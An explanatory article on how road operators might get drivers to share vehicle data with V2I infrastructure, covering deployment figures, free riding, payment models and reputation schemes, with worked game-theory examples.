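# How to get drivers to keep sharing vehicle data with road infrastructure

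## What vehicles send to the roadside and who decides

Vehicle-to-infrastructure (V2I) communication is the exchange of data between a vehicle and a road operator's equipment or servers. A car can send its position, its speed and what it has encountered on the road. The operator can send back the state of the next traffic light, a warning of ice, or a route around a blockage. V2I is one branch of vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication, which also connects vehicles with one another and with pedestrians' phones. American and Japanese projects began work on the idea in the 1970s, and road authorities in the United States, Europe and China now run it on public roads.

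The technology works best when many vehicles report. Traffic data from thousands of cars help everyone on the road, including people who sent nothing, but only the senders lose privacy and go to the trouble of sharing. A self-interested driver may therefore prefer to free ride, benefiting from data that others share while sharing none. One proposed remedy is a reputation score, which the operator bases on a driver's past conduct and uses to decide how to treat that driver later. The operator is whichever body collects the data and sets the rules and rewards, such as a road authority or a navigation platform. How well a score could work depends on what the data are, how much of a burden sharing them puts on the sender, and whether the driver has any say in sending them.

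### The path of one message

Suppose a car rounds a bend and comes upon a crash blocking one lane. Its onboard unit, the small computer and radio that handle V2I messages, creates a report with the time, place and kind of event, and attaches a digital signature. If the car is close enough, the report reaches a roadside unit, a fixed radio device that can sign, check or forward vehicle messages and is often next to a set of traffic lights. The roadside unit can do little without other equipment. USDOT's *U.S. Department of Transportation Update* (2025) lists nine components for a connected intersection, including the signal controller, the power supply, a data link to the back office and a source of exact position and time.

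The roadside unit can check the signature on the crash report almost at once, but checking that the crash happened is harder. *Proof of Travel for Trust-Based Data Validation in V2I Communication* (Suo, Mo and colleagues, 2021) describes how an attacker with valid credentials could invent vehicle identities and have hijacked cars send false reports. In its proposed remedy, Proof of Travel, vehicles vote on each event, and more weight goes to the votes of vehicles with a longer record of travel signed by roadside units.

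A report that passes goes on to the traffic management centre, the control room where a road authority monitors its network. Staff there can send an ambulance and plan its route, or draw a digital boundary around the site. Roadside units upstream may then broadcast a warning that appears on other drivers' dashboards before the bend. A signal controller may hold a green light for the ambulance or the diverted traffic, and a navigation service may send later cars down another road.

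Not all of this data needs to pass through a roadside radio. C-Roads' *9 years of C-ITS operations in Europe* (2025), from the platform that coordinates European deployments, describes a mix of short-range radio and mobile phone networks that complement each other. USDOT's *Georgia Event Showcases New Multimodal Trip Planning Tool* (2026) reports that US federal researchers showed a phone app in February 2026 that delivers safety alerts to dashboards over the mobile network. The choice of channel matters for reputation because a short-range roadside unit can confirm that a car passed it, whereas a distant server needs some other way to confirm this.

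Either channel allows free riding. A broadcast reaches every car with a receiver, and the crash warning is just as useful to a driver who has never reported anything.

### Three kinds of data and what they cost

Cars automatically and continuously send routine reports of their position and speed. Traffic engineers use these reports to time signals, because they show how long a queue is and when it clears. Any one car adds very little, so a driver can easily stop sharing without feeling guilty. Over a month, though, one car's reports show where a person sleeps and whom they visit. They also show when the driver was speeding. Suo and colleagues cite proposals to store V2I data in ledgers shared by roadside units, partly so that police can consult them after an incident. A driver could reasonably see that as a legal risk.

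Event reports are rare, but each one is valuable. Traffic management centres and emergency services use them, and Suo and colleagues cite studies which found that incident messages from vehicles help shorten emergency response times. Some reports are sent automatically, while others require the driver to press a button, which takes attention when the driver has little to spare. An event report poses a smaller privacy risk than a continuous trace because it places one car at one spot, but the sender may turn out to be a witness or a party to a crash. Drivers also have more reason to fake event reports than other data. For example, a driver might invent a jam in the hope of clearing the road ahead.

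Raw sensor data are the camera images, laser scans and wheel-slip readings from which the car's software might later derive an event. Road agencies want readings of weather and surface friction where their own fixed sensors are sparse. Map services want to combine many cars' observations into a live map. Carmakers want the data too. Volkswagen's head in China said that a permit for automated-driving tests in Hefei lets the company "collect data at scale" (Xinhua, *China Focus*, 2026). Sensor files are large, they capture bystanders who have not consented, and they may have commercial value that a company would rather keep. The boundary with event reports can shift, since a picture of a pothole becomes an event report once the car's software recognises the pothole and sends only its location.

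All three involve equipment costs. A car without a built-in V2I radio needs an aftermarket unit, and someone has to install it. For a pilot in Tampa, Florida, the local agency sought college students and instructors to install more than 1,000 units. Suo and colleagues argue that gathering proofs of travel places no extra burden on honest vehicles, because they were going to make the trip anyway. That is true of fuel and time, but drivers also give up privacy by collecting a signed record of the journey, and for many of them that may be the larger burden.

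### Who decides

The participant is whoever decides whether data leave the vehicle. This may be the driver, a fleet owner or the carmaker, and each weighs different factors.

A fleet owner often has a business reason to share vehicle data. USDOT's *Intelligent Transportation Systems (ITS) Retrospective Analysis and Looking Into the Future* (2026) reports that a Georgia test of signal priority on connected school buses cut stops by more than 40 percent and travel time by more than 13 percent. The bus broadcasts its presence and gets a green light. The driver doesn't have to choose whether to share, and the operator already has a reason to do so without a reputation score.

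Fleets also dominate the main American test programme, the V2X Accelerator, which has sites in Texas, Utah and Arizona. In 2025, USDOT presented plans for 215 onboard units in Utah and 400 in Arizona, all on fleet vehicles such as buses and snowploughs. Texas planned 275 to 300 units, including 100 for private vehicles and up to 100 for bicycles. Only about one in nine of the roughly 900 units was therefore for a private vehicle, so researchers can learn little from these sites about reluctant private motorists. Self-selection makes this worse, because V2X tests often rely on volunteers, as Suo and colleagues note, and volunteers presumably need an incentive least.

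Carmakers decide differently, through the features they build in and the default settings they choose. A car may share data until the owner finds the setting and turns it off, or it may ask for consent before sending anything. Because of inertia, the operator gets more data in the first case, even if every driver feels the same about privacy. The law can also remove the driver's choice. The European Union, for example, requires new types of car and van to carry eCall, which contacts the emergency services after a serious crash.

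An incentive therefore has to reach whoever controls the data. A toll discount for drivers will do nothing if the manufacturer controls the data and sees no benefit in sharing them. There is some evidence of this problem today. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), public bodies still have only limited access to privately held road-safety data, despite a joint platform meant to improve the use of in-vehicle data.

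### Deployment in 2026

As of April 2025, the United States had about three roadside units in operation for every onboard unit in a vehicle, according to the first, unverified figures that USDOT gathered. They showed 4,366 roadside units in operation and 6,449 planned, compared with 1,465 onboard units in operation. The department launched a national map of deployments in 2026, but describes it as a prototype and is still validating the data. On 14 December 2026, the Federal Communications Commission will remove from its licences all roadside units registered for DSRC, an earlier radio standard, and operators must move to its cellular-based successor.

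The national plan, USDOT's *Saving Lives with Connectivity*, calls for V2X on 20 percent of the National Highway System and at a quarter of signalised intersections in the 75 largest metropolitan areas by 2028. The V2X Accelerator is a step toward these goals. USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* reports that Texas and Utah held their readiness demonstrations in July and August 2026, with Arizona's planned for later in the year. Both demonstrations included vehicles with factory-integrated equipment, which spares owners the cost of fitting a radio.

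American agencies' most common existing uses of V2I in the 2025 figures were red-light violation warnings, signal priority and green lights for emergency vehicles. For a red-light warning, the signal transmits and the car only has to receive. With signal priority, the vehicle that sends the request gets the green. Of the six leading uses, only the collection of road weather data clearly requires a vehicle to provide data mainly for the benefit of others, so drivers have had little opportunity to free ride.

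Europe has the opposite ratio. A Toyota engineer estimated that it has 2.5 million equipped vehicles and around 3,000 roadside units, Traffic Technology Today reported in April 2026. The official figures measure road coverage. ERTICO's *Commission report on progress and new priorities for ITS deployment* gives about 32,700 km of the main trans-European road network with cooperative services, the European term for V2X. The European Commission also reports that safety-related traffic information services operate on 83 percent of that network, although six member states declared none. Since such information can come from cameras and fixed sensors, the 83 percent figure doesn't measure how many drivers share data. The Commission adopted common rules for cooperative systems in 2019, but the European Parliament and the Council objected, and the rules never took effect. Sixteen member states coordinate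 through C-Roads in the meantime, and work on new specifications has begun.

China has gone furthest in treating road, vehicle and cloud as a single public project, with pilots in 20 cities and 17 national test zones by Xinhua's count. By July 2026, those cities had installed more than 60,000 intelligent devices serving over 100,000 vehicles, according to 郭 (2026), *工信部：深入推进“车路云一体化”生产准入和通行试点*, a report from an industry ministry briefing. The figure covers devices of every sort. In Nanjing, only 456 of more than 1,600 devices were roadside units, and the rest included cameras and laser scanners, according to 南京市政府's *南京市“车路云一体化”建设三年规划*.

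Chinese carmakers are joining as well. Li Keqiang, chief scientist of the national innovation centre for connected vehicles, said in October 2026 that 22 domestic and foreign companies had signed up and that 21 models were in joint testing (东方财富网, *“车路云一体化”产业链初成 比亚迪、小米、丰田等22家车企入局*, 2026). Li expected the functions to reach production cars through dashboard apps within the year and to connect with the driving system in 2027. If that happens, manufacturers will have made many of the decisions about sharing before the car is sold.

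### A small game

Game theory gives a compact way to describe these choices. Suppose two commuters, Ana and Ben, drive the same road every morning and each decides whether their car sends its position and speed. Each car that shares lets the operator time the lights better, which saves Ana and Ben 2 minutes each. For the driver who shares, the lost privacy and bother are as bad as losing 3 minutes. A participant's payoff is the benefits minus the drawbacks they get from a given combination of choices.

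| | Ben shares | Ben does not share |
|---|---|---|
| Ana shares | Ana 1, Ben 1 | Ana −1, Ben 2 |
| Ana does not share | Ana 2, Ben −1 | Ana 0, Ben 0 |

If Ben shares, Ana gets 1 by sharing and 2 by holding back. If Ben doesn't share, she gets −1 by sharing and 0 by holding back. She does better by holding back either way, and so does he. Neither of them sharing is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no participant can gain by changing only their own choice. Both would prefer the top left corner, where they both share, but each could then gain by holding back.

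The operator can add a mechanism, meaning rules that turn what participants do or report into rewards, penalties and decisions. For example, it could grant a toll credit worth 2 minutes for every trip on which a car shares data. Sharing then brings Ana 2 minutes of saved time and 2 of credit against a burden of 3, so she gains 1 minute whatever Ben does. This mechanism is incentive compatible, meaning that participants do best for themselves by acting as the operator wishes. It is also individually rational, meaning that taking part leaves none of them worse off than staying out.

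A scheme can have one of these two properties without the other. If Ana must first buy a radio that costs her the equivalent of 4 minutes a trip, she still does best by sharing once she owns it, but she would have been 3 minutes a trip better off if she had never joined. If the operator gives the credit to anyone who enrols, whether or not their car sends anything, drivers lose nothing by enrolling but have no reason to share.

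A credit is also worth less to a driver if it arrives late. The discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the value of a reward one period later, here a month, relative to the same reward now. If Ana's credit arrives a month late, her gain from sharing becomes 2 + 2δ − 3, or 2δ − 1, which is positive only if δ is above 0.5. If it takes two months, her gain is 2δ² − 1, which is positive only if δ is above about 0.71. A reputation also involves a delay, since the driver gives up the data today and gets better treatment on a later trip.

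All of this assumes that Ana owns the car. If she drives her employer's delivery van instead, the employer becomes the participant and collects the toll credit, while she loses privacy. The mechanism may then satisfy both conditions for the employer and still leave Ana worse off.

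## Theory of a single choice to share

Ana's data improved her own commute a lot because she and Ben were the only two drivers. On a busy network, one car's data adds very little to the traffic information its driver receives. Suppose 100 drivers each decide whether to share data for one trip. Sharing costs the sharer 2 cents in lost privacy and inconvenience. It also slightly improves the traffic information, which is worth 0.1 cent to every driver, including the sharer. One driver's data therefore creates 10 cents of value in total, but the sharer receives only 0.1 cent of it and ends up 1.9 cents worse off.

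As in Ana and Ben's game, holding back is the dominant choice, meaning it leaves a driver better off whatever the others do. If the other 99 share, a driver gets 8 cents by sharing and 9.9 cents by holding back. But if all 100 hold back, they each get nothing.

Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept from using it. *Dynamic routing for social information sharing* (2016) treats shared traffic information as a public good that travellers both contribute to and consume. *Analysis of a Dynamic Voluntary Contribution Mechanism Public Good Game* (2018) recounts experiments in which groups provided less of a public good than would have been best for them, but still provided some, so the prediction of zero sharing is too pessimistic about how people behave. Some drivers will share out of goodwill, but the operator has to give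 the others a reason to share.

The calculation also assumes that the driver and the operator will never deal with each other again. This can be nearly true for cars that relay one another's messages. In *Stimulating Cooperation in Self-Organized Vehicular Networks*, Caballero-Gil, Molina-Gil and colleagues (2010) rejected reputation because two vehicles may meet only once in a long time, and proposed rewards instead. An operator that sees the same car every morning can remember how it behaved, which changes the theory considerably. Even without a record of past behavior, the operator can withhold the service from drivers who don't share, or pay those who do.

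### Reserving the service for sharers

*Security and Privacy in Vehicular Social Networks* (Jin, Khodaei and Papadimitratos, 2020) recommends that a network identify free riders and either remove them or limit their access to its services. Suppose the operator in the example sends traffic information only to cars that share. A driver who holds back now gets 0. A driver who shares alongside k others gets 0.1 × (k + 1) − 2 cents, which is positive if at least 20 others share. If everyone else shares, a driver gets 8 cents by sharing too, so universal sharing is now a Nash equilibrium.

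No sharing at all also sustains itself, because the first driver to join an empty service gives up 2 cents for information worth 0.1 cent. The operator has to get the service past this stage before the rule works by itself, and the fleets that dominate American test sites could help. If buses, snowploughs and fixed sensors already supply information worth 2 cents to each recipient, the first private driver gains 0.1 cent by joining.

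Excluding drivers who don't share also wastes some of the service's value. Suppose one of the 100 drivers is hiding from a violent former partner, and sharing is as bad for her as losing 12 cents. Her data would create only 10 cents of value, so it is better overall if she doesn't share. An open service would still give her 9.9 cents of benefit from the other 99 drivers' data. A reserved service would give her nothing, and nobody else would gain from her loss, because sending the information to one more car costs almost nothing.

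Withholding safety warnings from drivers who don't share data can also harm those who do. A driver who isn't warned of a crash around a bend may run into the queue behind it, hitting cars that did share. Drivers who don't share also still get some of the benefit, because informed drivers change the traffic for everyone. In the routing model of *Effects of Information Heterogeneity in Bayesian Routing Games* (2016), even commuters without information have lower travel costs when others have it.

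European law makes it hard to withhold these warnings. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 886/2013* (2013) requires warnings about eight kinds of event, including slippery roads, debris, unsecured accident sites and wrong-way drivers, to reach as many of the affected drivers as possible, free of charge where possible. The rule applies outside cities, on the parts of the main trans-European road network that member states designate. It defines "free of charge" as no extra cost at the point of use, which leaves open whether a demand for data would count as a cost. Even if it did not, cutting off everyone who refuses to share would conflict with the duty to reach as many drivers as possible. ASECAP (2025), the European association of toll-road operators, noted in November 2025 that the Commission was preparing a revision of the regulation.

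An operator could instead broadcast the warnings to everyone and reserve conveniences, such as arrival times and quicker routes, for drivers who share. If each accounts for half the value of the data, a driver who doesn't share gets 0.05 cent for every car that does. Drivers still have an incentive to share, but the service is harder to start because sharing pays off only if at least 39 others do it, up from 20.

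Luo and Tham (2014), in *Fairness and Social Welfare in Incentivizing Participatory Sensing*, propose a graded version, with traffic monitoring as their example. Each user states how much of the service they want in the next period, and the provider grants a quota based on that demand and the user's past contributions. If two drivers each want 10 hours, the provider has 12 to give, and one driver has contributed twice as much as the other, their fairness scheme grants that driver 8 hours and the other 4. Rationing traffic information creates an artificial shortage, since the provider could give both drivers all 10 hours at almost no cost. Rationing makes more sense for things that are scarce, such as green lights. Two cars on crossing roads can't both have the green light, so an operator wastes nothing by giving priority to the one that shares data.

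### Paying drivers to share

A payment leaves the service open to everyone. In the example, any amount above 1.9 cents per trip is enough. The operator could also hold a lottery among contributors, and *Mean-Field-Type Games in Engineering* (2016) shows that a suitably designed lottery can bring contributions to the level that is best for the group. In practice, drivers differ in how much they mind sharing, and an operator that offers everyone the same price can't tell who minds most.

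AlSaqabi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Framework for Private Data Sharing in Vehicular Networks*, base their model on this difference. The operator first announces the payment c1 for each reading a car sends, the number of readings per minute f, and the number of servers s that receive them. Each driver then accepts or declines. A car sends each reading to a randomly chosen server, and the servers combine the readings with a cryptographic method that hides each server's raw data from the others. Someone who breaks into one server finds only scattered points from a journey, and each server holds fewer points as the number of servers grows.

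A driver with privacy sensitivity e joins if

c1·f > e·L(f, s), where L(f, s) = 1 − exp(−((r + p)f + q)/s).

The left side is what the driver earns. On the right, L is a privacy loss between 0 and 1, based on how closely a snooper could reconstruct the car's route. The factor e converts this loss into the same units as the payment. The model has no currency, so a payment of 0.5 means half of what a driver with a sensitivity of 1 would demand for a complete loss of privacy.

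The paper uses r = 12.447, p = 0.1 and q = 10. With one reading per minute, a payment of 0.5 and 5 servers, L is 1 − exp(−22.547/5), or 0.989, so a driver joins if e is below 0.5/0.989, or about 0.506. If sensitivities are spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, the share who join is (0.506 − 0.1)/0.8, or 51 percent. The same calculation for the other server counts in the paper's simulations gives the following.

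| Servers | Privacy loss L | Highest sensitivity that joins | Drivers who join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.989 | 0.506 | 51% |
| 10 | 0.895 | 0.559 | 57% |
| 15 | 0.778 | 0.643 | 68% |
| 25 | 0.594 | 0.841 | 93% |

Here, better privacy protection reduces the payment needed to recruit drivers. With only 5 servers, the operator would have to raise the payment from 0.5 to about 0.83 to recruit 93 percent of drivers.

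### Checking the payment model

These percentages depend on r, which AlSaqabi and colleagues fitted to the movements of 2,927 Beijing taxis, recorded every minute for a day. They thinned each trip to one reading every two to ten minutes and measured how closely the thinned path matched the original. On their fitted curve, sending one reading every ten minutes to a single server already gives a privacy loss of 0.71. This is useful evidence that sparse location data still reveal a route, although a taxi's trips don't reveal a home and workplace as a commuter's do.

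The paper's p, q and range of sensitivities are assumptions. If a car sends nothing, f is 0 and the privacy loss should be 0 too, but with the chosen q and 5 servers the formula gives 86 percent. Setting q to zero removes the problem and raises the share who join from 51 to 56 percent with 5 servers and from 93 to 100 percent with 25. More servers still help, but the exact percentages depend on the arbitrary value of q.

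AlSaqabi and colleagues report that more frequent readings require a higher payment to keep drivers in, but their joining rule implies the opposite. The driver earns c1 for every reading, so income doubles when f doubles, while the privacy loss can never exceed 1. At two readings a minute and the same payment of 0.5 each, a driver earns 1.0, which is more than even the most sensitive driver could lose, so everyone joins. The loss is capped because the model measures privacy by a single route. Once a snooper can reconstruct that route, further readings add no privacy loss in the model, however much they might reveal about speeding or stops.

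The formula for the number of participants contains a plainer mistake. The number should be V·F(x), where V is the number of vehicles, x is the payment divided by the privacy loss, and F(x) is the cumulative probability, the fraction of drivers whose sensitivity is below x. Equation 4 is correct, but Equation 5, which should apply it to a log-normal distribution, uses the probability density (the height of the distribution's curve at x) instead.

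*Incentivizing Private Data Sharing in Vehicular Networks* (AlSaqabi and Krishnamachari, 2023), the earlier conference version, contains the same formula and uses a log-normal distribution with parameters 0 and 0.5. With those settings, the density gives 80 percent participation at x = 1 and 2 percent at x = 3, which would mean that tripling the pay drives nearly everyone away. The cumulative probability gives 50 percent at x = 1 and 99 percent at x = 3. The mistake doesn't necessarily affect the 2026 simulation of 100 vehicles, which compares each driver's sensitivity with the offer directly, and it doesn't affect the table above.

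The 2023 version also gave an optimal offer of 7.31 readings a minute, 15.12 servers and a payment of 0.00000357. These figures are best ignored, because the older formula for privacy loss gives almost zero at those settings, so drivers in the model would share their data for almost nothing. The 2026 paper replaces that formula and does not report a new optimum. Its profit formula couldn't determine how many servers to buy anyway, because it subtracts the cost of one server instead of all of them, and the cost per server falls as servers are added.

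### How much data is enough

In the 100-driver example, the last car to share adds as much value as the first. AlSaqabi and colleagues instead model the data's value to the operator as 0.99(1 − exp(−0.45·vf)), where v is the number of vehicles and f is the number of readings each sends per minute. When vf is 5, the value is 0.886, or 89 percent of the maximum. Raising vf from 5 to 10 adds 0.093, and raising it from 10 to 20 adds only 0.011.

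The two constants are fitted to data from Beijing taxis, but the flattening is mostly an assumption. To produce the values for the fit, the researchers divided the city and the day into cells and scored each cell with a formula they chose, in which the first reading is worth 0.974 and 99 more raise the total only to 0.989. The taxi data therefore show how quickly cars spread across the cells, but little about what a second or third reading is worth. The unit of v is also unclear, since five taxis could hardly cover Beijing. If v counts single vehicles, the first one is worth 0.36 to an operator who pays 0.5 for it. The percentages in the table show how drivers would respond to a payment of 0.5, not whether an operator would offer it.

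Traffic engineers have better evidence that a small share of cars can be enough. *Framework for Highway Traffic Profiling using Connected Vehicle Data* (2022) cites a finding that data from 1.5 to 2 percent of vehicles were enough to infer the total distance driven in Maryland. *Cooperative Vehicular Traffic Monitoring in Realistic Low Penetration Scenarios* reports good estimates for managing traffic lights when about 10 percent of vehicles took part. Estimates of average speed hardly depended on this share, because cars in the same queue move at similar speeds. Counting vehicles was harder, because the operator has to know what fraction of them is reporting.

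Small samples leave gaps. At a border crossing in El Paso, Texas, a commercial connected-car dataset had no vehicles in around 30 percent of the hours tested, according to *Framework for Highway Traffic Profiling using Connected Vehicle Data*. Quiet roads at night have the same problem, and they may be where ice warnings matter most. *Volunteers in the Smart City* (2018) assumes that a traffic service works only if 80 percent of the population contributes. That share looks far too high for a service that estimates average speeds, although one meant to detect every stopped car might need something close to it.

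Changing the 100-driver example shows why this matters for incentives. Suppose that when n drivers share, the information is worth 10(1 − exp(−n/10)) cents to each of the 100, and sharing still costs each sharer 2 cents. The 39th sharer adds about 2.1 cents of value across the whole group and the 40th adds 1.9, so the group gains most when 39 drivers share. Its total gain is then about 902 cents, compared with 800 if everyone shares.

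Free riding remains a problem, because even the first sharer gets back less than 1 cent. But reserving the service for sharers would now draw in too many drivers. With 39 drivers sharing, an outsider would gain nearly 8 cents by joining, even though the extra data are worth less than 2 cents to the whole group. All 100 would join, and the last 61 would bear a total burden of 122 cents to add about 20 cents of value. An operator would do better to pay for the data it needs and stop recruiting, or to ask each car for data on about four trips in ten. It would still have to check where the data come from, because data from 39 cars on the same motorway don't help drivers on the side streets.

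### When one driver's data reveal another's

A driver who shares no data can still lose privacy when someone else shares theirs, a possibility we have left out so far. If Ana and Ben live together and she shares her car's data, the record shows where he lives and perhaps when he is home. Economists call this a data externality, an effect of one person's sharing on someone who had no part in the decision.

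Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, work out what this does to prices. In their simplest example, a platform buys data from two people in order to estimate some trait of each, such as a preference or a habit. The platform values each unit of information it gains at 1, and each person values the same unit of lost privacy at v. The traits have a correlation ρ, which is 0 if one person's data reveal nothing about the other and close to 1 if they reveal nearly everything. A person will sell for a price that covers the privacy they lose by selling, over and above what the other person's data have already given away. When both sell, that price is

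v(2 − ρ²)²/(2(4 − ρ²)).

With no correlation, each person's price is 0.50v. At a correlation of 0.9, it drops to about 0.22v, because the other person's data have already revealed much of the same private information. The platform can then buy from both people for 0.44v in total, less than the 0.50v it would pay to buy from only one.

Now suppose that v is 2, so that each person values their privacy twice as much as the platform values the information. No sale should happen, and none would if their data were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.9, however, the platform pays each person 0.44 and both accept. Each loses privacy they value at 1.25 and so ends up 0.81 worse off, while the platform gains only 0.37 after the payments. Neither can avoid this loss by refusing, because the other's data would still reveal a good deal about them. In this example, the sale goes ahead for any v up to about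 2.8, although it does more harm than good whenever v is above 1.

Acemoglu and colleagues show that the problem arises when the data of people who care strongly about privacy are correlated with other people's data. If their data are unrelated to anyone else's, the market works properly. When the data are correlated, people as a whole would sometimes be better off with no data market, even if platforms compete. A low price for data, or a driver's willingness to give them away, is therefore weak evidence that drivers don't care about privacy.

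The payment model above leaves this out, because it assumes the driver's own decision causes the whole privacy loss L. Suppose the cars of neighbours and family have already caused half of that loss. The driver then weighs only the other half, and with 5 servers and a payment of 0.5, participation rises from 51 to 100 percent. The operator would see this as a success, even though drivers would have lost more privacy than before.

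However, drivers also benefit from one another's data, because they find out about the jam ahead, and this benefit is why too little sharing was a problem to begin with. *The Economics of Social Data* (2020) shows that other people's sharing can help or harm a person, depending partly on whether that person learns anything from the data. If only the firm learns, the effect is harmful. A network could therefore have too few cars reporting ice on rural roads and too many sending continuous traces from residential streets. Paying a uniform amount per reading would reward both equally.

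A tax set separately for each person could correct the price, but Acemoglu and colleagues consider that impractical. They propose that an intermediary process people's data before the platform sees them, removing whatever is correlated with other people. On a road, the intermediary would have to do this selectively, because the operator needs the speed that cars in a queue have in common. It would have to keep that speed and remove what the traces reveal about households and habits.

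## Theory of reputation over repeated trips

A payment for each trip works whether or not the operator has seen the car before. An operator that recognises returning cars can also make the service on later trips depend on whether the car shares data today. This reward costs the operator little because it already produces the service, but it only works if the driver expects to make later trips.

### When sharing beats a lapse

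Suppose that on each trip a driver in good standing receives a service worth b, such as quicker routes and priority at traffic lights, and bears a burden of c for sharing data. If the car withholds its data on one trip, the driver still gets the service on that trip and avoids the burden c. The operator then excludes the driver for the next T trips, with no sharing and no service, before restoring good standing.

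Each trip of exclusion costs the driver b − c, the net gain from taking part. With δ as the discount factor from one trip to the next, sharing therefore pays if

c ≤ (b − c)(δ + δ² + … + δ^T).

With b = 1.5, c = 1 and T = 4, the powers of δ must sum to at least 2, so the discount factor must be at least about 0.74. Other lengths of exclusion give the following minimum discount factors.

| Trips of exclusion | Lowest discount factor at which sharing pays |
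|---|---|
| 2 | None below 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0.68 |
| Permanent | 0.67 |

Lengthening the exclusion soon stops helping. Permanent exclusion simplifies the condition to δ ≥ c/b, which is the lowest threshold this kind of punishment can achieve. Making the service more valuable has a larger effect. If b rises from 1.5 to 2, four trips of exclusion are enough to keep any driver with a discount factor above 0.52 sharing data.

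Exclusion also deprives the operator of data. A probation trip, on which the lapsed driver shares data but gets no service, avoids this. The driver loses 1.5 on that trip, compared with 0.5 on a trip under exclusion, so a single probation trip deters a lapse whenever δ is at least 0.67, the same threshold as for permanent exclusion.

In these calculations, b includes only the part of the service that the operator can withhold. If half of the 1.5 comes from safety warnings that European rules require operators to spread as widely as possible, b falls to 0.75, which is less than the burden of sharing. No length of exclusion would then keep drivers sharing.

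### Drivers who rarely come back

The discount factor reflects both a driver's impatience and the chance that the driver never receives a future reward. A driver may move house, change jobs or sell the car before the next trip, which makes the reward worth less today.

Suppose that, for all these reasons together, a reward loses 1 percent of its value for each day the driver waits. Someone who drives the road every day has a discount factor of 0.99 from one trip to the next, so three trips of exclusion are enough to deter a lapse. For someone who drives it every 30 days, the factor is 0.99^30, or 0.740, slightly below the 0.741 needed for four trips of exclusion to deter a lapse. For someone who drives it every two months, the factor is 0.55, and even permanent exclusion is not enough.

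This comparison counts exclusion in trips. If the operator sets it in days instead, infrequent drivers are even harder to motivate. During a 30-day exclusion, a commuter misses the benefit on about 20 trips but a monthly driver misses it on only one, and losing a net gain of 0.5 once can't outweigh a saving of 1. Reputation therefore works best on commuters and delivery fleets, whose routes the operator probably already knows well. It works worst on visitors and on quiet roads, where each report is valuable.

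### A score that allows for mistakes

Excluding a driver after one missing report is harsh, because a faulty radio or a tunnel can block a message the car tried to send. *Reputation-based Incentive Protocols in Crowdsourcing Applications* (Zhang and van der Schaar, 2011) presents a more forgiving score, based on a model of websites where people post small tasks and pay workers in advance. A worker who has already been paid can skip the work, much as a driver who already has the traffic information can withhold data.

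Each worker has a whole-number score between 0 and a maximum K. Workers may take tasks if their score is at least a threshold h. After each task, the person who posted it reports whether the worker solved it, and the website updates the score as follows:

- A solved task adds one point, up to the maximum.
- An unsolved task removes one point if the score is above h, which serves as a warning.
- An unsolved task when the score is exactly h sends it to 0, and the website excludes the worker.
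- An excluded worker gains one point per period and may return on reaching h, so exclusion lasts h periods.

Reports are sometimes wrong, with a small probability α. Good work therefore earns a point with probability 1 − α, and skipped work still earns one with probability α. Doing the work raises the chance of a good report by 1 − 2α. If v⁺ is the value of the worker's future after a good report and v⁻ its value after a bad one, the worker will do the work if

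c ≤ δ(1 − 2α)(v⁺ − v⁻).

This constraint must hold at every score from h to K. Zhang and van der Schaar state three conditions for such a protocol to exist: the cost of the work must be low enough relative to the payment, workers must be patient enough, and the error rate must lie within a band. If the error rate is above the band, scores are too random to reward anyone reliably. The best protocols that satisfy the constraint have a high maximum score and a low threshold, because they exclude fewer workers at any time.

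### Why top scorers have the least to lose

The lower limit on errors comes from workers with the maximum score. They gain nothing from another good report, and they lose only one point for a bad one, which they can soon win back. Each extra point is also worth less than the last because it only protects against exclusion, which is already unlikely. Zhang and van der Schaar prove that the incentive is weakest at the maximum score, so whether the protocol can be sustained depends on the workers who have it.

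Suppose an operator sets the maximum at 5 points and the threshold at 4, and never makes a mistake. A driver with 5 points can withhold data on one trip, drop to 4, then share on the next trip and return to 5. By alternating, the driver shares only half the time and never risks exclusion. If the operator does make mistakes, a driver with 4 points could be excluded by mistake, so the driver has a reason to keep the fifth point. With b = 1.5, a discount factor of 0.95 and a burden of only 0.1, the scheme works if the error rate is between about 2 and 46 percent. With a burden of 1, it doesn't work at any error rate.

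The vehicle simulation in *Evaluating Granularity in Markov Chain-Based Trust Models for Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2026) has a similar ceiling on trust scores. One car started at the maximum of 0.9, so the rewards it earned for sending only true messages never raised its score.

However, the claim that the protocol fails without errors holds only if there is at least one warning. The definitions in the 2011 paper also allow the threshold to equal the maximum, in which case the first bad report leads to exclusion. With no errors, this is the basic condition from the start of the section, with T equal to h, and it works. An operator with accurate records could therefore exclude drivers after one bad report.

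The drawback is wrongful exclusion when records are less accurate. If the threshold and maximum are both 4 and the error rate is 5 percent, a driver who always shares is excluded about 17 percent of the time, and the lowest workable discount factor rises from 0.74 to 0.82. Adding one warning cuts wrongful exclusion to about 1 percent of the time, but it also lets top scorers lapse without penalty.

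A strict rule can be softened without making any lapse risk-free. *Rating Protocol Design for Extortion and Cooperation in the Crowdsourcing Contest Dilemma* (Lu, Xin and colleagues, 2017) uses only two ratings, good and bad. A worker with a good rating who misbehaves loses it with some probability, and a worker with a bad rating who behaves well regains the good one with some probability. Every lapse therefore carries a risk, even for a worker with a perfect record. Workers with a bad rating are paid less rather than nothing, so the crowdsourcing website need not lose their work.

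Permanent exclusion works badly when the system makes errors. If each trip carries a 1 percent chance of a false bad mark, an operator that permanently excludes drivers after one bad mark will have excluded 63 percent of fully cooperative drivers after 100 trips. *Socially-Optimal Design of Service Exchange Platforms with Imperfect Monitoring* (Xiao and van der Schaar, 2013) points out that such a system eventually collapses because everyone ends up with a low rating. The paper proposes that the platform consider how many users have had low ratings in the past and punish only as often as needed to keep users honest. It proves that, with two ratings and three possible recommendations, the losses from punishment shrink to nothing as users become very patient. Drivers would find this hard to follow, though, because the same rating could bring different treatment in different weeks.

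### From online workers to drivers

The same score arithmetic applies to drivers, with the value of the service to the driver in place of the worker's payment and the burden of sharing data in place of the worker's effort. The finding that top scorers have the weakest incentive depends only on the cap and the warnings, so it applies to drivers too.

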